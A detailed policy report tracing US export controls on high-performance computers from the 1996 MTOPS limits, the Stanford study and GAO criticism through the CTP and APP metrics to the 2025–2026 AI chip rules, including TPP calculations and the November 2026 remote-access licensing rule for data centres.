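*Building on the Basics*, the study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, was the main analysis behind the 1996 limits. It tried to derive a limit from the three premises behind the controls: the machines meet a military need, some countries are able to exploit them, and governments can control them. If all three hold, there should be a range of speeds within which a limit makes sense.

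The lower bound of the range is the speed below which control is impractical. Goodman and colleagues set it at the higher of two speeds: that of the fastest computers that Western governments and manufacturers could no longer track, and that of the fastest computers that countries of concern could get from other sources. By 1995 the first speed was higher, because Western servers had become faster than most machines built in Russia, China and India. To decide which computers were beyond control, the team considered their size and age, how easily owners could upgrade them, how many were in use, whether dealers sold them, and what the basic version cost. They assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after the first one shipped, when second-hand sales began.

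This gave a lower bound of about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, rising to 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. The team expected the bound to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The upper bound depends on military need. If a dangerous application requires at least 7,000 MTOPS, a limit above 7,000 leaves some computers that can run it uncontrolled. The team therefore asked engineers for the least powerful computer on which their work would still be useful. This question was unfamiliar to the engineers, who always wanted a faster computer. The team also used Defense Department data on about 700 applications, but it had only three months and could interview the people behind only a small fraction of them.

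They found two groups of applications above the lower bound:

- From about 7,000 MTOPS: developing acoustic sensors, processing radar images, and tracking targets from a ship by infrared.
- From about 10,000 MTOPS: military weather forecasting, processing data aboard unmanned aircraft, and simulating nuclear explosions for a country that had test data.

Goodman and colleagues thought that a limit of 7,000 MTOPS would protect almost as many applications as a limit of 4,000. They saw little reason to go higher at the time, because the first group of applications would then fall below the limit. The limits the administration chose in 1996 fit these findings closely, with 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3 and 10,000 for all buyers in Tier 2.

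The method also built in further increases. The lower bound projected for 1997, 7,600, was already above the start of the first group. A government that followed the method would then have had to raise its limit, even if it was still just as worried about foreign radar and submarine detection. Goodman and colleagues accepted this because they thought a limit on machines that governments could not track would fail anyway and would damage the credibility of the remaining controls.

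The team also thought that the controls had already lost much of their original purpose. Many of the research and testing applications it examined needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Basic nuclear weapon design and code-breaking no longer needed a computer whose export could be controlled, so the team concluded that these uses could not justify the controls any more. It recommended a review at least every 12 months, based on published methods and better data.

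### GAO's criticism and the replies

In September 1998, after American computers had reached Russian weapons laboratories without licences, GAO published an assessment identifying two serious weaknesses in the study.

The first claim was that computers below a certain speed were uncontrollable. GAO said the researchers had no empirical evidence for it. They had argued that the cost of preventing leaks was no longer tolerable, but had not estimated that cost. Their criteria were also vague. For example, they thought a model became difficult to track once enough units were in use, but they put that number anywhere from about 200 to several thousand.

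GAO also objected that the study had not assessed how countries of concern could use fast computers for military work, although its sponsors had asked for this. The applications it discussed were American. The principal author replied that the US government did not collect information about other countries systematically enough for such an assessment. The study had recommended gathering this information.

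GAO's criticism about the missing costs was well founded. Goodman and colleagues had interviewed manufacturers and compared prices, sales channels and numbers of machines, so they had evidence that tracking was getting harder, but none of it showed how many computers were escaping control. The second criticism was slightly too strong, because the study does contain a table rating selected countries' ability to use fast computers in several fields. However, the researchers offered the table only as a general indication and left the question to policymakers and intelligence agencies.

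Those agencies did not provide the missing analysis before the 1996 decision. A former Defense Department official told GAO that the department had not assessed the threat because nobody had asked it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how high-speed computers could help foreign nuclear programmes, but according to the Commerce Department, the officials revising the controls did not use it. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in Tier 3, less than half the speed that the study considered controllable.

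An assessment that the Energy Department completed for a House committee in June 1998 suggests that the same MTOPS limit could matter much more in some countries than in others. It concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had collected data from their own tests that May. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so many weapons, and a country designing its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers.

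The Commerce Department defended the 1996 decision, telling GAO that the old policy was a relic of the Cold War, that many military applications ran well on computers whose export nobody could control, and that a fast computer alone would not improve a country's arms industry. When GAO asked for the research behind these statements, Commerce provided only the Stanford study. The Defense Department said the study was only one of many sources. GAO examined the four sources officials named and found that the Stanford study was the only one they had cited consistently.

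Part of the dispute was about what "available" meant. GAO used the Export Administration Act's definition, under which a product is available abroad if a country can get enough machines of similar quality from non-American suppliers without restriction. By that test, computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to Tier 3 countries, because American companies dominated the market and their few Japanese and European competitors worked under similar controls. Goodman and colleagues were more concerned that American machines would leak through dealers and second-hand sales. Both views could be right, but they lead to different policies. Leakage is a reason to supervise dealers more closely as well as to raise the limit.

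### The follow-up study and the reviews of 2000 and 2001

The Stanford team published a follow-up paper, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, in April 1998. The team found that computers were still improving rapidly and discussed a proposal to judge each machine by the highest speed it could reach after upgrades. According to GAO, the team thought this would remove the worry about secret upgrades.

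Rating computers by their fully expanded performance would have had a large effect. A server with room for 36 processors of 400 MTOPS each has a CTP of 700 MTOPS if it ships with two. Fully equipped, it would rate 10,900, so even a civilian customer in Tier 3 would have needed a licence under the 1996 limits. Officials would have learned about every machine that could become dangerous, but most of the applications would probably have come from businesses with no plans to buy the other 34 processors. GAO recommended that the government study both this idea and physically altering computers for Tier 3 so that nobody could upgrade them beyond the permitted speed.

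The administration kept raising the limits. In December 2000, GAO published another report on the subject, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO now wanted to abandon MTOPS because the measure depended too heavily on processor speed and did not account for how quickly a computer could fetch data or move it between processors.

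Finding a replacement was harder. One option was to count processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor, and GAO doubted that a count would be more accurate. Another was to control the equipment that connects computers in a cluster. American companies told GAO that this could work only for some of the most advanced equipment, which was proprietary and needed the manufacturer's support. Ordinary switches and cables were cheap and available from many countries.

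Two other reviews in 2001 rejected MTOPS. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought controls on software would more reliably limit what Tier 3 countries could do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, saw no workable technical measure and recommended ending controls on computer hardware.

### Technology, industry pressure and military need

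Progress in computing best explains the general rise. In 1991 the limit was about 32 times the rating of an Intel 386, and in 2002 it was about 29 times that of an Itanium. The comparison makes the policy look a little more consistent than it was, since the 386 was an ageing desktop chip and the Itanium a new server chip. But it suggests that officials mostly kept the limit at a similar multiple of common hardware's performance. The 2002 increase was reportedly a direct response to the Itanium, because a popular server built with the chip would otherwise have needed a licence.

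The government still had a choice about where to set the limit. For more than three years it kept a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in Tier 3, well inside the range that the Stanford team called uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues themselves saw a use for a low limit if its purpose was to make officials look more closely at individual sales. Such a limit would have missed some machines and taken up exporters' time, but officials could still have caught a seller who named a weapons laboratory as the customer.

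Industry pressure helps explain the timing. The 1993 proposal for 2,000 MTOPS came from a committee whose job was to promote American exports. Goodman and colleagues write that the government tended to put off reviews until "a great deal of contentious pressure builds up from industry". A company had the strongest reason to lobby when one of its popular products was about to cross the limit, so the pressure and the technical change usually came at the same time, and their effects are hard to separate. The companies' claim that foreign rivals would take the business was weaker, given how little foreign competition GAO found in 1998.

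The government's poor knowledge of military needs made it easier to keep raising the thresholds. The Stanford team had identified a group of important applications between 10,000 and 15,000 MTOPS. The July 1999 increase moved the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 into that range, and the next increase moved it above the range. This could have been justified, for example if clusters could by then do the same work. The law required the president to report to Congress on the military uses of computers at each new level and on the effect on national security. GAO found that the administration's reports did not clearly identify the security interests at stake at different speeds. The reports relied instead on how widely available the computers were, and neither "widely available" nor "controllable" was defined in law.

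The thresholds also kept rising because presidents could not abolish the controls alone. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls on fast computers because no meaningful measure existed. The defence authorisation act for 1998 required them, however, so he could only raise the limit, which he set at 85,000 MTOPS. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those parts of the act, and presidents continued to adjust the limit.

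### Why CTP misjudged real performance

Because CTP measured only theoretical speed, two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in practice, depending on how fast they moved data and how well a problem divided among their processors. Goodman and colleagues write that an Intel Paragon, which combined many small processors, could sustain only 40 to 50% of its peak speed when turning radar signals into images. They put the efficiency of such machines at 10% for processing sound from a new type of underwater sensor array. A traditional supercomputer with a lower CTP might therefore have been much more useful to a navy hunting submarines.

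Officials wanted a quick calculation that did not depend on software. Given that, the researchers thought the formula worked about as well as any single measure could, and they did not blame its designers.

By 2006 the problem was worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that CTP did not properly distinguish between clusters of cheap processors and vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a row of numbers, which suits many scientific and military calculations. Because CTP largely added up processors, it arguably understated the performance of vector machines relative to large clusters of ordinary chips.

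CTP also counted calculations on short numbers. Chip makers had added circuits that process several short numbers at once for video, sound and graphics. These circuits raised a chip's CTP but did little for scientific work that needs 64-bit precision. According to the bureau, CTP could therefore overstate the scientific capability of such systems by as much as a factor of two. The Power Mac G4 had such circuits, and they accounted for much of the speed Apple advertised.

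### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments tested computers and reviewed what the government used them for. The result was a new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which Wassenaar Arrangement members adopted in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security put it into effect on 24 April 2006.

The calculation has three steps:

1. For each processor, count the additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more that it can perform in one clock cycle. Shorter numbers do not count.
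2. Multiply this by the clock frequency to get the processor's peak rate, R.
3. Multiply each R by a weight, W, and add the results: APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The bureau chose these weights after comparing the two types on a range of applications and on a standard test called Linpack. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers of at least 64 numbers each. The last condition excludes ordinary chips with small multimedia circuits. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of adjusted operations a second.

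Suppose a computer has 200 ordinary processors that run at 2 gigahertz and perform four 64-bit operations per cycle. Each has a peak rate of 8 billion operations a second, or 0.008 teraflops:

APP = 200 × 0.3 × 0.008 = 0.48 WT

A computer with 200 ordinary processors, each with a peak rate of 0.008 teraflops, has an adjusted peak performance (APP) of 200 × 0.3 × 0.008, or 0.48 weighted teraflops (WT). This is below the limit of 0.75 WT, so most exports would need no licence. If the same computer had vector processors with the same peak rate, its APP would be 200 × 0.9 × 0.008, or 1.44 WT, and a sale to Tier 3 would need a licence. Under the new limit, a computer with ordinary processors could reach a peak of 2.5 teraflops without a licence, while a vector machine could reach only about 0.83.

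The formula is simpler than CTP because it has no coefficients for the connections between processors. But it still does not account for the speed of those connections, apart from the rough allowance in the weights. The bureau had considered measures that included memory and connection speeds, but rejected them because exporters would have needed even more confidential data from manufacturers. Computers joined by a local network still do not count as one machine, so the new measure left ordinary clusters uncontrolled. Critics cited by McLoughlin and Fergusson complained that a limit in teraflops merely replaced one measure of speed with another.

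The bureau gave fuller reasons for the 0.75 WT limit than officials had given for the 2,000-MTOPS limit in 1996. It cited the two departments' tests, the government's ability to control the most advanced machines, and what Tier 3 countries could already achieve with different types of computer. It did not publish a list of the military applications the limit was meant to protect.

The 0.75 WT threshold exempted every computer that had been exempt from the licence requirement at 190,000 MTOPS, along with some faster ones. By then the controls affected very few sales. The bureau expected licence applications for fast computers to fall by about 90%, or six applications, over the next six months, but said the number might rise again as manufacturers released faster systems.

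## Conditions on who may use exported AI chips

The safeguard plan is still part of American export law. As of 17 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on applications (*Part 748*) require anyone applying to export a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country to include a plan signed by the end user. The requirement also applies to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and it covers re-exports, transfers within a country, and parts for upgrading a computer already there.

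Exports of AI chips mostly depend on newer conditions, which concern the companies that run data centres and those that rent computing from them, whereas the old safeguard plans dealt with the individual users of one machine.

### Whether the old rule covers AI servers

The paragraph on safeguard plans does not define a high-performance computer or mention AI. The next two paragraphs of the same supplement, on "Artificial Intelligence commodities", require the exporter to submit a purchase order and state the chips' Total Processing Performance (TPP), but not to submit a safeguard plan. This suggests that BIS handles AI hardware separately, but the wording does not exempt an AI server that also counts as a high-performance computer.

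Some AI servers are very fast by the older measure. The sample plan on the bureau's website, *Standard Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, is for a server of 0.80 weighted teraflops. Nvidia gives the H200, an AI chip it began shipping in 2024, a peak of 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second. If officials treated it as an ordinary processor, with a weight of 0.3, a server with eight H200s would rate:

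8 × 0.3 × 67 = 161 WT

That is about 200 times the rating of the server in the sample. Other AI servers would score much lower, because AI work mostly uses numbers shorter than 64 bits, so a designer can leave out 64-bit circuits without making the chip worse at AI.

On a literal reading, an exporter sending H200 servers to a Tier 3 country might therefore have to give BIS a safeguard plan. It is unclear whether BIS asks for one. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's summary of the rule that BIS issued in November, does not list the paragraph among the main deletions, so it was probably still in force in December 2026.

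### The programme for approved data centres

The closest recent equivalent of a safeguard plan was the data-centre version of the validated end-user programme, which BIS introduced in October 2024. It let companies that BIS had approved in advance receive AI chips for a data centre without a separate licence for each shipment. In January 2025 BIS split the programme into a "universal" authorisation, which let a company based in a listed country build data centres in most of the world, and a "national" authorisation, which covered a single country.

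BIS set these conditions on the operator and its customers:

- Before approval, officials considered whether the operator could prevent the misuse and diversion of computing resources, and whether it would accept on-site reviews by the US government.
- If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed authorisation.
- The operator had to certify how it would use the chips before the first shipment, and could not use them for the weapons-related and other activities restricted by Part 744 of the regulations.
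- Every six months it had to report which chips it held and when they had arrived. The holder of a national authorisation also had to list its current customers.

Like a safeguard plan, this arrangement combined a signed promise with records and a right of inspection. But BIS approved the operator, not the users, and learned the customers' names only from a report. The report for January to June was due on 15 July, and its list of current customers might not have included one who rented thousands of chips in February and left in May.

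The programme had little time to work. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which had created the two kinds of authorisation. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The November 2026 rule then removed the data-centre authorisation, Holland & Knight report.

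### H200-class chips for China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow shipments of the H200 and similar chips to China. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with case-by-case review of licence applications, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an article in The Computer & Internet Lawyer. The United States still banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

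Several of the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) rule concern the chips themselves. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory must check the technical capabilities of every shipment before it leaves.

The main condition on users is that the Chinese recipient must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. "Know your customer" is a banking term for checking who a client is and who owns it. The recipient must keep out, for example, organisations that the regulations bar because of their military or weapons work.

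PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that if the recipient will rent out computing, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is there. The exporter must also verify the recipient's physical security and its limits on remote access and on transfers of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

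This is close to the 2004 procedure, which required exporters to declare remote sites before receiving a licence. The declaration was easier then, because a university could name the two institutes that would share its computer. A Chinese cloud company can name its first customers but not those who will sign up next year. After delivery, the safeguard depends on the recipient's own checks, and a Chinese company may find it hard to refuse a customer its government favours.

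### Data centres in the Gulf

The United States required licences for AI chips going to most Middle Eastern countries before the Diffusion Rule, and kept that requirement when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had approved G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

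The November 2026 rule includes a specific licence requirement for the Emirates. According to Holland & Knight, the requirement does not apply to transactions that involve only certain entities the government has approved in advance. Officials therefore judge the operator first, much as they did under the validated end-user programme.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly a Gulf licence limits who can use the chips. Under BIS's regulations, the government publishes information about licence applications only if a senior Commerce official approves. By contrast, the standard safeguard plan of the 2000s was public, although officials could add conditions to it in private.

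### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The conditions described so far apply to hardware that needs a licence because of its destination. Until November 2026, they apparently let a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips rent them in a third country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of AI chips.

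BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

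TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit equals about 760 H200s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this low because the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would have let a company export more than twice as much without a licence.

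The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company, the change of use counts as a "transfer", and the operator needs permission even if it did not import the chips. To continue, a centre that already provides "significant" computing to such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027. The rule does not define "significant", but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12-million limit.

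To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, an exporter must ask the data centre how it checks its customers and who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the exporter must keep records of those checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. Ignorance therefore protects an exporter less than it did under the 1996 rule on "known" military customers.

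It is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale point out that the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. BIS now says that a rule from October 2023 already applied if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. It advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves. The *Toaster* article treats this interpretation as a retroactive ban, since the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing.

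| H200s at a foreign data centre | Rented to a Chinese company | Covered by BIS's reading of the 2023 rule? | Above the 2026 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | Yes: 60% of the total | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No: 10% of the total | Yes |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and a Senate version has sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would authorise BIS to license remote access. It had not become law by mid-November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* a bipartisan push to put stricter chip controls into the year-end defence bill.

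### The old and new conditions side by side

The table compares the safeguard plans with the AI chip rules of 2025 and 2026. It includes the data-centre programme, which has ended, because that programme's conditions were the most detailed.

| Condition | Safeguard plans, 1996 to the 2000s | AI chip rules, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | The computer centre gave each person an account and barred citizens of listed countries | The operator checks customer companies, their headquarters and their owners |
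| Remote access | The buyer needed permission; remote sites often signed too | China licences: the recipient must block unauthorised users. November rule: a licence is needed above 12 million TPP |
| Permitted work | Only the uses approved in the licence | Mainly bans on certain uses; commercial recommendation systems are exempt from the November rule |
| Logs | Records of users and programs, kept for one or two years | Records of customer checks; in the ended programme, chip inventories and some customer lists |
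| Inspection | American officials could visit on short notice | On-site reviews in the ended programme |
| Who signs | The end user, and sometimes its government | In the ended programme, the data-centre operator. Under the November rule, the exporter must collect information from the operator |

The biggest change is in who counts as a foreign user. In 1996 the restrictions depended on a person's citizenship. An Iranian student at a Brazilian university needed special permission to use its American supercomputer, regardless of who paid for the work. Under the November rule, the restrictions depend on a company's ownership rather than the user's nationality. The limit therefore covers a French engineer in Paris who works for the subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not a Chinese engineer at a French-owned company.

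This suits the present concern that Chinese companies will train powerful AI models on American chips. Training such a model takes far more computing than one visiting scientist could use unnoticed. But it also means that the operator has to trace ownership, which is harder than checking a passport because a company's ultimate parent may be hidden behind several other companies in different countries.

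The newer rules also require less daily supervision. None of the conditions in the table requires American staff at the data centre or the approval of each program. The right to visit remains important where officials suspect that chips have gone missing. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed on site. The company rents computing in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the case is still under investigation. A visit can establish whether the chips are in the building, but it is less useful for identifying people who use them remotely.

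### From a few hundred users to thousands of tenants

A supercomputer centre of the 1990s might have had a few hundred users, few enough for a committee to discuss each one's project. A large cloud data centre may have many thousands of customers, each renting part of its equipment. Some of the old conditions would still be practical at that scale.

If a data centre with 20,000 tenants spent half an hour a year checking the identity and ownership of each, the checks would take 10,000 hours a year, or the work of five or six full-time employees. Difficult cases would take longer, but a large company could manage it.

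Nobody could inspect all the programs by hand. If 20,000 tenants each start 50 jobs a day, the data centre runs a million jobs daily, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than 83,000 hours. Many jobs would also start automatically, with nobody to ask about their purpose. Separating development from production would fail for the same reason, since software companies may change their programs several times a day.

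Tenants may also have customers. A company in Singapore might rent 2,000 chips and use them to run a chatbot for the public, or sublet them to other companies. The data centre's operator would know the Singapore company but might not know any of its customers or their users.

The November rule is meant to cover those people by applying to computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company. Holland & Knight explain that this includes a tenant from another country who trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The exporter needs a licence if it has reason to know about the arrangement. In the 1990s a similar condition barred a supercomputer's users from doing work on behalf of a restricted national. That condition was hard to enforce even in one building, and the November rule is harder to enforce because the exporter may be two or three contracts away from the person doing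 the work.

Misuse is easier to detect when it involves training a large AI model, which may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A few minutes of weapons calculations, by contrast, could go unnoticed in a supercomputer's ordinary workload. The operator will certainly notice a customer that large, at least from the size of its bill. A customer could try to hide by renting 700 H200s from each of five providers. Each would supply about 11 million TPP, which is below the limit, and the rule combines data centres only if they are "linked" and share work as a single pool. However, training one model across five data centres is slow and difficult, and connecting them well enough to do it might make them count as linked.

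### Whether a provider can tell what a customer is computing

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving computing providers a formal role in regulating AI. Providers would secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing, and act against those who broke the rules. The paper argues that they could do much of this without reading customers' data. They could use information they largely have already to determine the type of work, such as training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing it used.

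Sorting jobs in this way is called workload classification, and it is possible because different kinds of AI work use the hardware differently. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips typically work in step for days or weeks and exchange results at regular intervals. When it runs a finished model for the public, smaller groups of chips answer separate requests, and the load varies with the number of users. A provider can see these patterns in its records of chip use, network traffic and electricity.

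Training is harder to distinguish from ordinary use with some newer methods. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computing looks like ordinary use. A customer could also disguise a training job by adding pauses or pointless traffic, but would then get less useful work from the chips it was paying for.

Even with perfect classification, a provider might know that a customer had run a large job without knowing what problem it solved, as with the usage logs of the 1990s. Training a model to summarise legal documents and training one to analyse intercepted messages could use the same chips for the same length of time. Network patterns also do not show whether a Singapore company is training a model for a client in China.

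Most of the November rule avoids this difficulty by limiting who can be a customer and how much computing each customer receives, an amount the provider can measure exactly. The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on sites such as online shops and social media, does not avoid it. According to WilmerHale, a system does not qualify if anyone designs or uses it to generate new content.

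Applying the exemption requires knowing what the customer is computing. The data centre must provide computing only for the exempt systems, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A provider could probably notice if a customer that claimed to be ranking videos began a month-long training run on 5,000 chips. But recommendation systems also need training, and some now resemble language models, so the provider would struggle to prove that the run was outside the exemption. It would have to ask the customer or look at the program. The similar exception for banks and shops in the 1990s was easier to police, because staff could see that a clerk had access only to a fixed application.

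### Objections on privacy and cost

Closer inspection would expose a customer's trade secrets. A provider that examined programs and data could see an unreleased AI model or a hospital's medical records. Some providers also develop AI models, so their customers would have to show valuable work to a competitor. *Governing Through the Cloud* responds that a provider can learn the type and amount of computing from non-confidential information. This is a good answer if the government wants to find large training runs, but a weaker one if it wants to know a model's purpose.

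Customer checks raise a separate privacy problem. A foreign data centre may have promised its customers confidentiality, or local law may forbid it to identify them. The November rule makes little allowance for this, since BIS draws the same conclusion whether a data centre cannot provide information or refuses to. An operator could ask customers for permission to share their details, but it might lose those who refused.

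The burden of compliance is hard to estimate. Crowell & Moring warned in January that licensing remote access could disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years had been based on the understanding that their services were not exports. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on everyone from chip designers to cloud providers. Both firms advise companies on such rules, so they have some interest in stressing the difficulty, but operators will clearly need to know more about who owns their customers.

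Whether the 12-million limit leaves small customers alone depends on how BIS counts. The *BIS Targets Remote Access* article describes the limit as applying to computing for "a company", while Holland & Knight and WilmerHale refer to companies in the plural. If BIS adds all of a data centre's Chinese-owned customers together, 95 small firms with eight H200s each would exceed the limit. The operator would then have to check the ownership of every customer, including those that rented a single server.

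## Whether performance limits on AI chips will erode in the same way

The conditions on data centres and their customers apply only to chips fast enough to appear on the control list, so they depend on a performance limit, as safeguard plans once did. The MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, and some critics of the AI chip controls expect the new limit to rise in the same way.

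### Calculating Total Processing Performance

TPP rates a single chip. Its full definition, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions a second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in training or running an AI model. Data sheets usually count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their ratings.

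For the H100, the AI chip that preceded the H200, the data sheet from NVIDIA gives a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A footnote explains that this speed depends on "sparsity", a way of skipping zeros in the data, and that the chip is half as fast without it. The rule counts only the speed without sparsity. The data sheet has already counted each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the calculation is:

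1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page for users of the university's computers, confirms both the speed and the halving. The result is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip processes them half as fast. For 64-bit numbers, it is only 67 × 64, or 4,288. The exporter must use the highest value and accept the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, much as under the CTP formula.

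The 2023 rule controlled data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP was 3.3 times that limit. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, says that the H100 and H200 exceed the limits by almost ten times. That is correct only for the lower threshold of 1,600, which applies to chips with high performance for their area.

The rule measures this "performance density" by dividing TPP by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, above the limit of 5.92 for such chips, and faces the same controls as an H100. If its area were 800 square millimetres, its density would be 2.5 and it would not be controlled at all. The density test is presumably meant to stop manufacturers from selling small, efficient chips that a customer could combine to match the power of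 the banned ones.

The table compares several chips with the 4,800 limit. The figures for the Chinese chips and the H20 come from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, and the figure for AMD's chip comes from Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. The B200's rating is calculated from the 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second that SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* gave before the chip's launch.

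| Chip | Manufacturer or designer | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia, for the Chinese market | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon (China) | 4,493 | 0.9 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei (China) | 5,120 | 1.1 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei (China) | 12,032 | 2.5 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| MI325X | AMD | 20,800 | 4.3 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 36,000 | 7.5 |

### How the limits changed between 2022 and 2026

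BIS first set limits for AI chips in October 2022. The limits matched the performance of Nvidia's A100 almost exactly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, and Nvidia and Intel responded with weaker versions of their chips for Chinese customers. The original rule covered a chip only if it met the performance limit and could also exchange data with other chips at high speed, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by slowing the connections without changing the processor. In 2023 BIS replaced the test of connection speed with a test of performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

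That revision tightened the controls, whereas the MTOPS limit only ever went up. It also let exporters send some of the less powerful data-centre chips to China after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had 25 days to demand a licence application, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). Congress had created a similar procedure for computers in 1997, with a ten-day review.

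The first large relaxation came in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the 4,800 limit but added a second one that determines how officials treat an application. They now review exports from the United States to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. For faster chips, they start from a presumption of refusal. The MI325X is only 1% below the new TPP limit, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit existing products again. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said in the BIS announcement that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

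The November 2026 rule on remote access added the 12-million limit for data centres. Holland & Knight say the rule's requirements apply to chips in the control list's existing entries, so the 4,800 limit was probably still in force in December 2026.

The new review limit is 4.4 times the old control limit, but H200 sales to Chinese buyers still need a licence, with conditions attached. When officials raised the MTOPS limit in the 1990s, exporters could ship the newly exempt machines without applying for one. The limit on whole computers has followed that older pattern more closely, rising from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70 in the 2023 rule.

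### The argument that the MTOPS history will repeat

The American policy analyst James Lewis, in *H200*, compares the supercomputer controls with those on AI chips. He says that buyers could get around the MTOPS limit by combining chips that were below it, and that officials had to keep raising it as chips improved. He thinks the earlier controls also encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, and he expects the AI chip controls to do the same. He accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but thinks these effects are too small to justify the damage to American companies.

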